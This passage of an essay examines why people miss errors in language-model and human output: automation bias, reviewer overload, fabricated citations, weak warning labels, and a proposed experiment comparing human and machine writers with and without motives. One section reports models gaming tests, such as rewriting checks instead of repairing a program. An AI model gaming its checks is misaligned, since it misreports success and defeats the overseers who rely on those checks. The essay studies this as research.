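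Deference to automation, or "automation bias", is a better explanation in their case. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before chatbots. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong AI output. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* suggests that people in some fields may also follow a model to avoid being accountable for errors.

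Reviewers are also short of time. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Time pressure may affect the search for honest mistakes more than the search for cheats. In *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, people with less cognitive capacity did worse on descriptive card problems, which is consistent with checking plain facts taking effort. If cheater detection is automatic, as its proponents claim, a tired reviewer might still look for cheats after giving up on ordinary mistakes.

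People also miss innocent errors made by humans, which can help to separate these explanations. Proofreaders miss misspelt words, and auditors miss wrong formulas in spreadsheets. Topaz says that older citation errors were mostly careless ones, such as wrong page numbers, and many of those got into print too.

Comparing human slips with machine mistakes can't show whether people miss errors because there is no motive. Both lack a motive, so the motive explanation predicts that people will miss both. If people missed one more than the other, that would be evidence that it matters whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Testing whether motive matters also requires errors that somebody made deliberately.

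People also miss deliberate fakes. Topaz's team found two authors whose names appeared on eleven papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references between them. The pattern suggests a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers for sale. If so, the references came from cheats with plenty to gain, and they still passed review. The reviewers presumably didn't suspect the authors, so the case doesn't refute the idea that people search better when they are suspicious, but it does show that a motive doesn't help reviewers catch fakes until somebody suspects it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research which found that people seldom assess whether someone is telling the truth unless prompted.

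Checkers that did not evolve to look for cheats also miss errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in a table of facts that people had taken from ten publications, then asked a language model to review it. The model caught one of the ten wrong dates and one of four passages of unrelated text. It caught none of the 40 cells where the researchers had swapped entries, and it cited page numbers in support of the swapped entries. A model learns from human writing and might pick up human habits, but nobody would attribute its failures to a mechanism for catching cheats.

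### Warnings, instructions and danger

If people simply forget that machines make mistakes, a reminder should help. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested such reminders in a randomised trial on clinical decision-making, and their title states the result: *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also concludes that warning labels may be a weak safeguard. A general warning doesn't identify which statement is wrong, and checking takes as much work as before.

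More specific instructions look promising but are hard to get right. Researchers have tried to identify the kinds of question on which a model tends to fail and teach users about them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied why this hasn't fully succeeded. They found that such patterns exist, but automated methods need to get better at discovering them. They also propose measuring whether users can predict where the model will fail, which is closer to measuring how people search for errors than a final score is.

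Invented references list an average of 1.81 authors, fewer than real ones, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. A program that used this and similar clues gave the invented reference a more suspicious score in about 88% of random pairs of one invented and one real reference. A filter this good could catch roughly 80% of invented references while wrongly flagging 20% of real ones.

Because invented references are rare, most of the references the filter flags would be real. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, 37,000 references would include about 100 invented ones. The filter would flag 80 of them, along with 7,380 real references. A checker would have to look up about 93 flagged references to find each invented one, instead of 370 without the filter, which is about a quarter of the work but still tedious.

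Another approach is to give people reasons to doubt the machine. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants guessed the answer to a question, saw a language model's guess and could then revise their own. They moved towards the model's guess, but less so when it was wrong, which suggests they could partly tell right guesses from wrong ones. Some participants also saw arguments from the model for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. Perhaps the arguments for the wrong answer persuaded some people when the model was correct.

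Explanations of a single answer seem to help less. In the study of blood diseases, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased responses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

Since people search well for accidental violations of safety rules, presenting an error as a danger might work better than warning that it exists. The medical experiments don't rule this out, even though doctors know that a missed cancer can kill. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial were treating fictitious patients, and none of the experiments compared dangerous errors with harmless ones. Participants also weren't told about a specific hazard before they started checking, as they are in the card stories. It is still an open question whether a sense of danger helps people check machine output.

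### When a machine has something to gain

Some machine violations serve a goal. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI both reported that models had gamed tests, pursuing a good result by means the testers hadn't intended. For example, a model told to repair a program until it passes a set of checks might rewrite the checks instead. It would then get the credit without meeting the requirement, whatever its intentions. This fits Cosmides and Tooby's looser sense of cheating, which includes creatures that cheat by design, like the bird that feigns injury.

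The argument about missing motives doesn't apply to gaming if the checker knows what the model is rewarded for. She can then look where gaming would increase the reward, starting with the checks. But she may not look there if she assumes all machine errors are innocent, and looking only for gaming may lead her to overlook an ordinary mistake such as a wrong date.

### The same errors from a person or a machine

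None of the studies described here showed participants identical errors and changed only what they believed about the source. Such an experiment would need both human and machine sources, each with and without a motive to cheat. If it compared only a dishonest person with a careless machine, a difference in how often participants caught the errors could come from either the dishonesty or the type of source.

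Suppose that participants check 40 claims in a report, each with a link to its source. Four claims, chosen at random, are false. Everyone learns that about one claim in ten is wrong, pays 10 cents to open a source, and earns $2 for each error found, so a check is worth the same whoever wrote the report. Four groups get different descriptions of the writer:

| | Deliberate errors | Innocent errors |
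|---|---|---|
| **Person** | A freelancer paid by the claim, who makes up figures to save time | A freelancer paid by the claim, who sometimes misreads figures |
| **Machine** | A language model whose owner is paid by the claim and has set it to make up figures it can't find | A language model whose owner is paid by the claim, and which sometimes gets figures wrong |

If people search less because they see no motive, they should open fewer sources when the errors are innocent, whether the writer is a person or a machine. If they defer to automation, they should open fewer sources for both machines. If the trouble is only that errors are rare, the text is fluent or time is short, all four groups should do about equally well. The first two explanations could both be true, in which case people might open the most sources for the dishonest freelancer, fewer for the careless one and fewest for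 the innocent machine.

Another possibility is that a motive increases checking of the freelancer's work but not the machine's, because participants don't think of a program as a cheat even when its owner profits. In that case, telling people the owner's motive would do little to improve their checking of machine output.

The researchers would record the four stages separately in each session. The sources a participant opens show where she searched, and the errors she marks after opening a source show what she noticed. Afterwards, she would say whether she thought each error was deliberate and whether the client should keep using the writer. With 64 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups.

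A second round could test the effect of danger by having half the participants check drug doses for a hospital ward and half check answers for a pub quiz, for the same pay. If the card results for safety rules carry over, the hospital group should check more often for innocent errors, and the gap between its checks for innocent and deliberate errors should be smaller. If people still opened fewer sources for the machines than for the freelancers, deference to automation would be the more likely cause.
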